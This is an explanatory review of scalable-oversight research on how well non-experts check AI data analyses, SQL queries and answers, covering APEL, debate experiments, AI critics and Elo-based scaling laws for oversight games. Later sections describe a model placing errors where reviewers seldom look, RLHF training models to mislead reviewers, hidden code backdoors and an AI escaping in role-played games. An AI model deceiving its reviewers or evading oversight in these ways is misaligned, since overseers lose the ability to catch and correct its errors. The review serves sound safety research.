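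Accuracy depended a good deal on how the answers were combined. It was only 67% when the researchers used one randomly chosen student's answers and discarded every candidate that contradicted them. The full method pools several students' answers and estimates how error-prone each student is and how difficult each database's subject is. It makes these estimates without the answer key, by checking how well each student's answers fit with other students' answers and with Codex's weights.

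### Mistakes in the experts' queries

To get a reliable answer key, two of the researchers answered APEL's questions themselves and discussed every disagreement. Where their answer differed from the output of SPIDER's query, they replaced the query if they considered their answer strictly better and kept it if the request was ambiguous. They corrected 61 of the 240 queries, and SPIDER's corresponding author endorsed the changes.

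The experts' score of 75% is the share of their queries that these corrections left unchanged. The tie between students and experts therefore depends on an answer key that the researchers made with the same tool the students used. A mistake that SPIDER's query shared with every candidate would have been hard to find with that tool.

Some of the mistakes are easy to miss when reading a query. One expert query, meant to list singers with their number of concerts, left out singers who had never given a concert. Another counted republics by looking for exactly "Republic", so it would have skipped any country listed as a "Federal Republic". A tiny table can expose the first mistake, because a reader can see that a singer in the table is missing from the output.

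In other cases the experts were following a convention. When a question asks for the youngest person, SPIDER's query returns one name even if several people are tied, while people who see the tie want all the names. Zhong and colleagues explain that SPIDER's creators preferred short, plausible queries because the models of the time were weak. So although the students did as well as the experts, this doesn't show that they were equally skilled. The students were deciding what the answer should be, which was easier than writing a query that always produces it.

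Newer collections have the same problem on a larger scale. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports an audit in which an AI agent flagged possible errors and SQL experts made the final decisions. The audit found faults in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of those the researchers could check in Spider 2.0-Snow. These figures include ambiguous questions, so not every faulty example has a wrong query. But when the researchers corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, one system's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, and it moved from seventh to first place among 16. BIRD also supplied the tasks for the QueryGenie experiment and for the comparison of AI-written with hand-written SQL, so the accuracy figures from both warrant a little caution.

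### How much of the gap APEL recovered

How much of the gap to expert accuracy APEL recovered depends heavily on who counts as the expert. All three values below use Codex's 59% accuracy as the baseline.

| Reference | Accuracy of the reference | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| SPIDER's original experts | 75% | 100% |
| Best available candidate every time | 88% | 55% |
| Every query correct | 100% | 39% |

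The 100% is the relevant figure for a company that wants to know whether students with APEL could replace the people who labelled SPIDER. A quarter of the resulting queries are still wrong, however, so it doesn't mean the oversight problem is solved. The 55% is more useful to a researcher who wants to improve the questions, because it leaves out requests for which Codex never wrote a correct query. The 39% is the relevant figure for someone who has to act on the results. It is also closest to Bowman and colleagues' standard, the best supervision anyone could provide, because the researchers' careful consensus defines what counts as correct.

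Another reason the original experts are a poor reference is that they made many mistakes on hard requests. The gap recovered, measured against them, ranges from 33% on easy requests to 150% on hard ones.

Mistakes by the students explain much of what APEL failed to recover. In a simulation on a larger set of SPIDER requests, the researchers replaced people with a program that always picked the right output. Accuracy rose from 72% to 91%, and 94% of requests had a correct candidate. The program therefore achieved 86% of the possible improvement, compared with 55% for the students. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different answer keys.

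### Where the questions stop helping

APEL can only select a query that Codex has written. For 12% of the requests no candidate was correct, so perfect answers would not have helped. A student may pick "none of the above" because no candidate is correct, but in the worked example that answer leaves every weight unchanged. The system should probably respond to it by generating new candidates. A stronger model would also write a correct query more often.

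Better candidates don't help if the request is unclear. One request asks how many friends Kyle has, but the database can contain two students called Kyle. Some student participants wasted a lot of time guessing what such requests meant. Somebody else had written the requests, so they couldn't ask. Unclear requests are common. *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) cites a collection of 2,459 conversations in which users asked SQL experts for simple queries, and clarification was necessary in 31.9% of those conversations.

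When the person answering also made the request, a system can ask them what they meant. *AmbiSQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this with multiple-choice questions. Chan and colleagues choose clarifying questions by expected information gain, as APEL does, but their questions show pieces of SQL, so they mainly suit people who can read SQL. Even the most informative question is of little use if the person can't answer it, and APEL's limit on the size of the database is a crude way to keep its questions answerable.

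The system also has to detect when a request is ambiguous. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 311 tasks with ambiguous questions about real databases. GPT-6 Sol answered 74.6% correctly when the researchers gave it the intended meaning, but 51.8% when it had to find the ambiguities itself and ask a simulated user about them. It identified all the ambiguities and their possible readings in only 40.8% of the tasks. The older GPT-5 wrote worse SQL but found more of the ambiguities, and it scored higher overall, at 57.9%. Today's models evidently get many queries wrong that they could write correctly if they asked the right question first.

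APEL's remaining requirement is that people can recognise the correct output by looking at the data. A small table doesn't guarantee this, because some questions required adding 170,115 and 50,456, or averaging eight nine-digit numbers. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the number of rows is a poor measure of effort and suggest estimating the mental work each question takes.

### Could it reach confounding or the choice of model?

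Most consequential analyses involve harder decisions than how to count singers. Suppose a shop wants to know whether its new packaging reduces returns. One candidate analysis compares all orders, and another compares orders within each type of product. In this invented table of 20 orders, they disagree:

| | Old packaging | New packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Glassware | 2 of 2 returned | 4 of 8 returned |
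| Books | 1 of 8 returned | 0 of 2 returned |
| All orders | 3 of 10 returned | 4 of 10 returned |

The new packaging looks worse overall but better for both kinds of product because of confounding, where a third factor influences both the thing under study and the outcome. Here the warehouse used the new packaging mostly for glassware, which people return more often anyway. The table is within APEL's limit of 30 rows, and a manager who knows the warehouse might well see that the fair comparison is within each kind of product. So small examples can probably reveal some confounding to people who have never heard the word.

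But if the two rows were labelled "arrived broken" and "arrived intact" instead, eight of the ten parcels in the new packaging would have broken, compared with two in the old. The new packaging would then be causing returns by failing to protect the goods, and comparing parcels within each row would hide this. The comparison of all orders would be the right one, even though every number is the same.

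APEL's update rule assumes that the request and the database together determine the correct output. For a question about causes, the correct output also depends on how the data were produced. The system would have to ask about this directly, for instance by asking whether the warehouse chose the packaging according to the product. A manager can easily answer that question, but somebody has to know that it matters. If the new packaging also went out with a more careful courier, and nobody recorded the courier, no candidate analysis would account for it and no small table would reveal the problem.

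Choosing between statistical models is even harder. If one model forecasts 140 returns next month and another 155, nobody can tell which is closer by looking at 20 rows. Once the month is over, a computer can score both forecasts without human help. Small cases could still reveal some plainly wrong behaviour, such as forecasting a negative number of returns. They might also have helped with the label leakage that Ma and colleagues found, where an AI agent's models learned to predict the agent's own rule for who was likely to leave. A non-expert who saw the record of one employee working late could say that it doesn't show she left. But most of the trained models in that study had this error, and when all the candidates share a mistake, their answers don't differ on it, so the system wouldn't ask a non-expert about it.

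Zhong and colleagues' own test beyond SQL was much more modest, using regular expressions (patterns for matching text) and a simulated annotator. Accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, the highest possible with the available candidates.

### Questions before the work begins

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, from February 2026, has users answer questions before the model does any work. The task is to write a requirements document for a website from a single sentence such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The system divides the task into a tree of small topics. For each topic, the user chooses or ranks a few options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system records the preference and revises the remaining topics to fit. After the last topic, a model writes the document.

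The researchers had models write a detailed target document for each of 37 real websites, and treated it as what the user wanted. The score is the share of the target's requirements that the new document meets, according to a model acting as judge. In the main experiment another model, DeepSeek-R1, played the user:

| Model writing the document | No interaction | Ordinary chat | Structured questions |
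|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline 54% improvement is the relative gain over ordinary chat with Gemini, which did worse than no interaction. Compared with no interaction, the deference baseline here, structured questions added 9 points for Gemini, 2 for Claude and 19 for GPT-5. The paper describes the documents as expert-level, but the best average still missed a third of the requirements, and no expert steered the same models for comparison.

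A simulated user makes the test easier than a real person would. DeepSeek-R1 could see the whole target document, so it always had a specified preference to answer from. The researchers compared it with people on 272 questions. The people agreed with each other 72.2% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 gave the answer they had agreed on in 67.7% of those cases. Hu and colleagues also found that simulated users often revealed details that the system hadn't asked about. Restricting the user to fixed options probably reduces this problem, but may not remove it.

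There is very little evidence from people. One hired non-expert used the system with GPT-5 on ten cases, working from requirements the researchers supplied. The scores rose as the person answered more questions, and the person reported having detailed control. The researchers don't compare these cases with chat or with no interaction, so the result doesn't show that the structured questions worked better than either. Human judges also scored some finished websites and preferred those built with the method, but this checks the scoring rather than whether people can steer the model.

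Users can still defer to the model when it asks them small questions, as one published exchange with a human user shows. The model asked three questions about a website-monitoring tool and marked an option as recommended in each. The person answered "recommended" to two of them. The finished document lacked both the programming interface and the command-line tool that the target required. A user who relies on the model's recommendations isn't adding much supervision.

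The researchers also trained the model that asks the questions, using only how often simulated users answered "don't care" as the signal. When GPT-5 wrote the documents, this raised the average score from 61.6% to 62.9%. Adding scores based on the target document raised it to 65.9%. Feedback from non-experts therefore helped, but most of the gain came from feedback that a non-expert couldn't have given. A model trained this way might also learn to ask about whatever interests users and avoid important topics that seem dull to them.

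Questions asked before the work begins can't show whether the code written afterward is correct. APEL can catch a faulty query, but only if the person answering its questions knows what the request means.

### How the two studies fare on the five conditions

APEL comes close to a full sandwiching experiment. The researchers scored Codex and SPIDER's experts on the same 240 requests, and Codex did worse. They didn't ask the students to write SQL unaided, but people who have never used SQL would presumably get almost nothing right. The steering study scored its models working without help, but it didn't score non-experts or experts working alone.

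In APEL, expert knowledge entered the experiment in two small ways. The prompts for Codex included up to eight expert-written queries for the same database, which probably raised the baseline. When a student's final answer contradicted SPIDER's label, the interface prompted the student to explain why they hadn't chosen the labelled answer. Students could have learned SPIDER's conventions from this, including its mistakes. In the steering study, the target document is both the user's intention and the answer key, and it contains details, such as the command-line tool, that a real non-expert might never have thought of wanting.

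Both studies score the finished product and compare their protocol with deference, though the steering study makes that comparison only for simulated users. APEL's measure is stricter because it counts a query as correct only if it is equivalent to the one in the corrected key. The steering study relies on a judge model. The researchers' main evidence that the judge is reliable is that three models agreed with each other 87–90% of the time, but the models could also agree because they make the same mistakes.

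The studies differ most in whether the model had an ability that it wasn't using. Codex wrote a correct query for 88% of the requests but ranked it first for only 59%, so it had more ability than its first choices showed, and the students' answers brought out part of it. The models in the steering study mostly lacked information about what the user wanted. Supplying that information is useful, but it is different from getting a model to reliably use an ability it already has.

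## Oversight experiments on other tasks

Few of the data-analysis studies were designed to test oversight. Researchers have mostly tested it on other tasks, such as judging whether an AI's answers to questions about law, medicine, science or short stories are right. Some of these tests showed large gains and others showed none. Comparing the tasks helps explain which parts of data-analysis review non-experts can do.

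### People working with an unreliable chatbot

In their 2022 trial, Bowman and colleagues used a chatbot that recalled facts well but often made mistakes in arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. It is weak by current standards, so the trial is now interesting mainly for how people worked with the chatbot. Each participant answered 100 questions with its help and then 100 others without it.

| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Stories with a five-minute limit (QuALITY) |
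|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, voting | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, simply asked | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimate) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Working with the model helped on both tasks, but probably for different reasons. On the exam questions, much of the gain may come from people accepting the model's answer whenever they didn't know the answer themselves. Recchia and colleagues took the link between long conversations and wrong answers as a sign of this strategy, and the link also appeared in a replication with a stronger model. On the stories, they found no such link in either dataset.

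The story participants could check the model's answers against the text. They asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, or searched the text for an unusual word it had mentioned. They couldn't read 5,000 words carefully in five minutes, but they could find one sentence and see whether it supported the answer. A manager who can't write a query can check a total in a similar way if she can look at the rows behind it.

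The voting results fit this explanation. Without the model, voting added nine points on the exam questions, presumably because people knew different things. With the model, it added less than three, as expected if people accepted the same wrong answers. On the stories, voting added nine points with the model, perhaps because people checked different passages and so made different mistakes.

Participants on the exam questions also developed ways of questioning the model to check its answers. They asked for facts and definitions before revealing the whole question, which one participant said prevented them from "getting primed" by a false answer. They presented each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between, and looked for inconsistencies. But the model often accepted participants' wrong corrections, and participants sometimes believed false claims that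 sounded confident. Bowman and colleagues didn't compare these tactics with plain questioning, so it isn't clear how much they helped.

### The same tactics on harder questions

Recchia and colleagues, a team led from Modulo Research, taught these tactics to participants in the first of two experiments, which they released in July 2025 and later published in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference. In this preliminary experiment on law, surgery and Lojban, 192 people guessed the answer to each question, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Their overall accuracy was 71%, below the model's own 75%.

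Each participant received three questions that the model had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong. Participants gave the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, a catch rate of 38%. Their overall accuracy implies a false alarm rate of about 18%, if undecided answers count as rejections. When a quarter of the model's answers are wrong, the catch rate must be more than three times the false alarm rate for participants to be more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Here it was only about twice as high.

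The 38% figure overstates how well participants oversaw the model. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the chat. In another 12, participants found the answer by luck, prior knowledge or some other route that had little to do with questioning the model. In the remaining 40, they exposed a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies.

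Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. They were not clearly more accurate overall than the other half (73% against 69%), but in an exploratory analysis they were more accurate when the model was wrong. If the arguments made no difference when the model was right, the four-point gap would correspond to participants catching about 46% of the model's errors with the arguments and 30% without.

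The gain is useful, but it may not come from better judgement. People who had read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer in general, and the researchers found no clear sign that these people were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The probabilities they gave were further from the truth on average. Recchia and colleagues write in one place that GPT-4 produced the arguments, while participants chatted with the weaker GPT-3.5, so some of the benefit may have come from a better model.

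### Twenty minutes of research

The participants in that experiment spent a median of seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, gave them 48 questions over several weeks and let them search the web.

For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that such answers were usually correct, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of research, they gave final estimates. Half of the participants also received up to six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help check its answer.

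The research questions didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%.

On average, people also became more confident in the model's answer as they researched it, even when it was wrong. Their notes suggest this happened because many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. One participant, checking a wrong answer about hearsay, found several legal exceptions that seemed to fit and saw no reason to prefer the other option. A wrong answer to a hard question can contain many true statements, so someone who checks them one by one will keep finding support.

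This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what you already believe. The bias wasn't complete, since people moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. The research questions may also have been too weak to counteract the bias. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions written for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

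A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was tiny, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random. Still, the web evidently contained enough information for some non-experts to do well, and the AI's answer added little to what people could find themselves.

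The model's answer might have added more if people had seen it only after giving their own. Suppose a person working alone is right 73% of the time, the model is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On questions with two options, they would agree about 62% of the time, and the shared answer would be right in 89% of those cases. A manager could accept those answers and send the rest to an expert. In practice the shared answers would be right less often, because people and models tend to fail on the same hard questions. Reading the model's answer first also removes much of the benefit, because the reviewer's agreement is then weaker evidence that the answer is right.

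Recchia and colleagues warn that their null results apply only to the simple protocols and settings they tested, and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. For example, they did not test a debate with several rounds, and their questions required specialist knowledge that people may not gain from 20 minutes of reading.

### Judging a debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested AI debates in a set of experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

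Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges talked with a single AI consultant that had to argue for an assigned statement, right or wrong, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had also found an advantage for debate over a single consultant in a 2025 experiment on claims about COVID-19.

The rise of 16 points probably overstates the benefit. The percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate and 80 dealt with a consultant. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the final one (57.6% against 48.8%) about one time in four. The debate group also began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may be regression to the mean.

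Combining several judges worked better than relying on one. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of small groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

The human judges would have scored far higher by deferring to any of five commercial models that the researchers considered less capable than the debater. Those models answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly without seeing any debate. The comparison is a little unfair, because debate is meant for situations where nobody can trust a model's direct answer, but it shows how much of the available knowledge failed to reach the judges.

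### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did find a way to get more accurate results than by deferring to the AI. They asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. A separate AI rater searched the web and judged the same sentences. The rater was right 87.7% of the time. People working alone averaged 75.1%, or 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote.

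The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the rater was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer among people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving just these sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways to help people with the difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this kind of help, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%. If the AI's ratings of the other sentences stayed the same, people must have been right on about 85% of the difficult ones.

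The claim panel tested by Law and colleagues combined evidence with verdicts. Jain and colleagues separated the two and found that evidence alone was more useful on the items where the AI's verdict was least reliable. For a data analysis, this suggests showing a doubtful reviewer the filtered rows without the AI's opinion of them.

With 91.3% accuracy, the fact-checking method closed about 29% of the gap between accepting the AI rater's verdicts and perfect accuracy. APEL's students closed 39% of the equivalent gap with their choices on tiny databases. But the AI made 85% of the fact-checking decisions without human involvement, and the method depends on the AI's confidence being lower when it is wrong. The assistant that counted units for Alex might have done so in all 50 runs, in which case his question would never have reached a reviewer.

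As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the aids that suggested an answer made them perform worse. A company that tests an aid on new staff can't assume it will still work a few months later.

### Whether AI critics can fill the gap

A second model can also help reviewers by describing errors in the work. Such a critic would be especially useful for data analyses if it identified the missing checks and steps that people often overlook.

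*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 as critics. The models had to decide whether a long answer was correct and, if it wasn't, describe what was wrong. Another model then judged whether the description matched an expert's.

| Flawed material | Best model named the error | Experts named the error |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
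| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons | 40% | 26% |
| Answers about Lojban, sentence by sentence | 87% | 87% |
| Answers about surgery, sentence by sentence | 82% | 85% |

The medical comparison may be less impressive than it looks, because the 34% comes from one clinician and several working together might have done much better. Skill also varied between models. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising flawed solutions to graduate-level science problems, but worse at identifying what was wrong with them. This matters because a non-expert reviewer can do little with a warning that doesn't identify the error, but may be able to check a specific complaint.

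Critics did worst on bad reasoning that led to the right conclusion. Data analysis has many such errors. For example, a query that counts rows instead of distinct products gives the right total in any month when no product appears twice. If the company saves the query and reruns it every month, the error will eventually produce a wrong figure. But even the experts often disagreed about such cases, so part of the 40% may reflect ambiguity in the answer key.

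Newer critics still miss many errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several recent models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but pooling the output of all the systems raised the total to 93, so a company that wants a second opinion would do better to use a different model.

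All seven errors that escaped every system were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported all their measures. The result fits an earlier test in which AI critics found most of the planted additions to an answer key but few of the planted omissions. The systems evidently caught some other omissions, though, since Litvak deleted text for many of the errors. He turned to deletions because the models had found his first set of errors too easily, so the final set is harder than a random sample would be.

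Omissions are also easier to check in a data analysis than in a paper. If a paper doesn't mention a statistical adjustment, a reader can't tell whether the researchers skipped it or just didn't report it. A critic with the code and data for an analysis can check whether a step was skipped. For example, it could count the duplicate rows in an order table and see whether the total changes without them. Critics may therefore do better on data analyses than on papers, though they still have to think of counting duplicates.

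Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could be the larger problem for a non-expert. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and about seven of those 51 matched planted errors. Many of the others may be sound, since the original papers also had faults. Running the AI cost only 30 cents per paper, but checking its comments at five minutes each would take a person more than four hours per paper. A non-expert may also be no better at judging the comments than at judging the paper.

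Critics are therefore most useful to non-experts when they back up a complaint with simple visible evidence. For example, a shop manager gets little help from "the model ignores seasonality" alone, but she can see the problem herself if the critic also shows her a chart of her own sales peaking every December next to a forecast with no peak.

### Task, interaction and incentives

In other tasks, as in data analysis, reviewers miss many errors and tend to build on the AI's reasoning once they have seen it. The freelancers who searched for support resemble P15, who checked the assistant's count of returns against the assistant's own explanation. Reviewers also have trouble with omissions in both kinds of work, and AI critics have at least as much trouble with them as people do.

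The results differ on whether non-experts can add anything to a capable model. Students in APEL scored 16 points higher than they would have by deferring to the model, and people answering questions about stories under a time limit beat the chatbot's best score by ten points. Freelancers who had 20 minutes and full web access did not improve on the model.

Differences between the tasks probably explain most of this. People can check an output against one of APEL's tiny tables by looking at it, and they can check a quotation by finding it in the story. But someone who finds a relevant rule of evidence still has to know whether another rule overrides it. Data analysis includes both kinds of task. Checking a filter is like looking up a quotation, while deciding whether a comparison is confounded can be more like answering the law questions.

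The form of the interaction also seems to matter. Bowman and colleagues got good results from free conversation, but participants who used the same tactics on harder questions did worse than the model. What participants see, and when, may matter more. APEL asked students to choose among several outputs instead of approving one proposed answer, and the most successful fact-checkers saw evidence without a verdict. The freelancers saw the model's answer and a full argument for it before they began their research. No experiment has varied the task and the order in which participants see information independently, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

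Incentives explain much less. Higher pay doesn't help people recognise decisive evidence if they don't know what it looks like. Bowman and colleagues paid a flat rate and still saw large gains. In the first Modulo experiment, telling people about a possible bonus had no detectable effect, but the reward was rather indirect, since it depended on how well an AI performed when it imitated their questioning. In the second, 39 of the 106 freelancers received $15 for each correct answer. Without the research questions, these 39 scored 74%, the same as those who received no such bonus, and they too became more confident in wrong answers. Virk and Liu had also paid business professionals to find flaws, with little success.

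Confidence can be too high on average and still be higher for correct answers, so the studies' findings about it are compatible. Ma and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were more confident in their notebooks, with no clear sign that the notebooks were better. The judges in the debate experiments were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. A manager could use reviewers' confidence to decide which reviews to recheck first, but "85% sure" doesn't mean an 85% chance of being right.

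## What carries over to models that no available reviewer can match

Suppose an experiment shows that managers with a well-designed display catch half of the errors in an assistant's analyses. Experts could check everything that assistant did, which is how the researchers know the catch rate. A company now wants to rely on the same display a few years later, when its assistant uses methods that nobody it could hire understands. To do so, it has to assume four things:

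1. People at work review analyses about as well as people in the experiment did.
2. The stronger model's errors are about as easy to notice.
3. The same catch rate is still good enough when errors are rarer.
4. Somebody would find out if review stopped working.

The assumption about rarer errors often fails on arithmetic alone. When errors are rare, review beats accepting everything only if the catch rate is many times the false alarm rate, and the reviewers whose rates can be estimated fell far short of that ratio. The other three assumptions depend on how people and models behave.

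### Why oversight may be harder than the experiments suggest

An answer key lets researchers find out which aids help reviewers, who never see the key themselves. But researchers can only build a key for questions that experts can settle. The DataSpace benchmark team removed every task on which its experts could not agree, and a company can't remove such questions from its own work. Without a key, a developer could easily keep a display that makes managers more confident and drop one that makes them more accurate.

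The errors in the data-analysis studies were either unintentional mistakes by a model or faults that researchers planted. A model trying to mislead people could put its errors where reviewers seldom look. For example, all 20 professionals in the study by Ma and colleagues failed to notice that the code never performed a cleaning step described in the text.

Training could unintentionally push a model in that direction. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that training a model on a stand-in for reviewers' approval made reviewers accept more of its wrong answers. Later work has not confirmed this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found faults in the training setup that probably inflated the effect, though they did not repeat the part with human reviewers. The original team stands by its claim in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*,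 arguing that cutting texts short is common in popular training software.

The skill gap between reviewer and model was also fairly small in many of these studies. Several of the people who struggled with AI-written queries knew some SQL, and a manager can follow an explanation of a filter. Research on other tasks suggests that a larger gap leads to worse results. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI usually did better than either alone if the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone if the AI was better. They also describe an experiment in which a single AI consultant argued its case to a judge. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

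Anyone can rerun an analysis or open an intermediate table, but many decisions based on an analysis can't be repeated this way. If a shop changes its packaging on an assistant's advice and returns fall, it can't replay the same months with the old packaging to see whether the advice was right. This difference is easy to exaggerate, though, because code written by a very capable model still runs and the rows behind a total remain visible. As models become more capable, reviewers will probably lose less of their ability to rerun an analysis than of their ability to understand its method.

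### Why it may be easier

Participants usually reviewed analyses of strangers' data. A shop manager reviewing her own figures knows that the warehouse closed for a week in March, so she may notice if an analysis treats that week as a collapse in demand. She also knows what she meant to ask, whereas Gu and colleagues' participants had to learn the goal from a written description.

This advantage should last as models become more capable, because a manager will still know what happened in her warehouse. But it only helps her catch errors that her knowledge bears on. She may see that a forecast ignores the closure and still not know whether the model should have used a different statistical method.

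The sessions were short, typically 30 or 40 minutes for several pieces of work. More time would help a reviewer finish a useful check they had already found, but it won't necessarily help one who doesn't know what to look for. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, for example, became more confident in wrong answers during 20 minutes of research.

Reviewers also had little training. Someone who uses the same assistant every week could learn that it tends to confuse units with products. But people learn from mistakes they find out about, and silent errors often go undiscovered. A new model may also have different weaknesses, which would make some of what the reviewer learned out of date.

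Participants in several studies couldn't ask follow-up questions. In ordinary use, Alex could have asked, "Did you count units or different products?", and the assistant would very likely have told him. Questions like this can also reveal omissions, such as duplicate rows the assistant never removed, but the answers come from the model under review. A manager can protect herself by asking to see the duplicate rows instead of for reassurance.

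Most participants worked alone, while employees can ask colleagues. Groups caught more errors than individuals in Panko's spreadsheet experiment. Some of this benefit would remain with a much stronger model, because a warehouse supervisor and a marketing manager know different things about the same sales. But no colleague can redo the analysis, as Alex's colleague did, once the model's work is too difficult for anyone to do.

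The studies therefore probably understate how well people can catch misread requests and implausible claims about their own business. They are more likely to overstate how well people will catch errors in method, where a stronger model's advantage would be largest.

### How oversight changes as the skill gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure what happens when the overseer falls further behind. They had AI models play games in which one model oversees and another tries to defeat the oversight. They matched many models against each other to estimate how the result depends on each side's capability.

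They used Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a score. If the overseer has rating *G* and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

Each model has separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent in each game. It also has a general rating, for which the researchers used its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The researchers modelled each game rating as a line with three parts. Below some level of general capability, a model can't play the game properly, so the line is flat. Above that level, the game rating rises steadily with general capability. The line is flat again at the top because more capability no longer improves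 play, as with a perfect player of noughts and crosses. Models that wrote programs to play a simple counting game followed roughly this pattern.

The upper plateau could matter a great deal for data analysis. If a manager can see the three returned orders behind a total, even an extremely capable AI may be unable to make a wrong total look right. A causal claim about packaging leaves much more room for a clever but wrong argument. This is a guess about how Engels and colleagues' model would apply, since they didn't test data analyses.

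They tested four games and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general capability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Which side gains more from extra capability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other players to find the one hidden enemy | Overseer | 13.5% |
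| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseer | 9.4% |

A judge who flips a coin would succeed 50% of the time, so debate's top result in this table is less impressive than it looks. It is more encouraging that stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at winning on the main set of questions.

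Backdoor Code is the game closest to reviewing an analysis. One model inserts a fault that makes the program give a wrong result on a chosen input but still pass its ordinary tests, and the overseer reads the code without its comments. Even the strongest opponents did not clearly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers in the games played. The 10% estimate therefore seems to depend on extending the fitted lines well beyond the tested models, and it deserves less trust than the game results.

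Stronger models did better at inserting faults mainly because more of their faults worked. They were no more likely than weaker models to get a working fault past the overseer. This is some evidence against the idea that errors automatically become harder to see as models improve. But Engels and colleagues say the faults were often obvious to people, so the result may not hold for subtler ones.

### Overseeing in several steps

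The estimates in the table allow for oversight in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee an even stronger one. Using more stages makes each one easier, but it also creates more chances to fail, because every stage has to succeed.

Invented ratings can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose game skill rises point for point with general capability, and the overseer has a 600-point advantage against an opponent of equal capability. The final system is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer. In a single step, the overseer would be 400 points behind in the game and would succeed 9% of the time. With six equal steps, each overseer faces a system only 167 points more capable, so it is 433 points ahead in the game. Each step then succeeds 92% of the time, and all six succeed 62% of the time.

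If the overseer's advantage were only 200 points and the final system were 500 points more capable, the chance would be 15% with one step, 18% with two and 16% with three. So adding steps helps a lot only when the task strongly favours the overseer.

People would probably take part directly only in the first step of a chain of oversight. A manager might establish that a modest checking program is reliable, and that program would then help to check a stronger assistant. Experiments on human reviewers can therefore inform only the first step.

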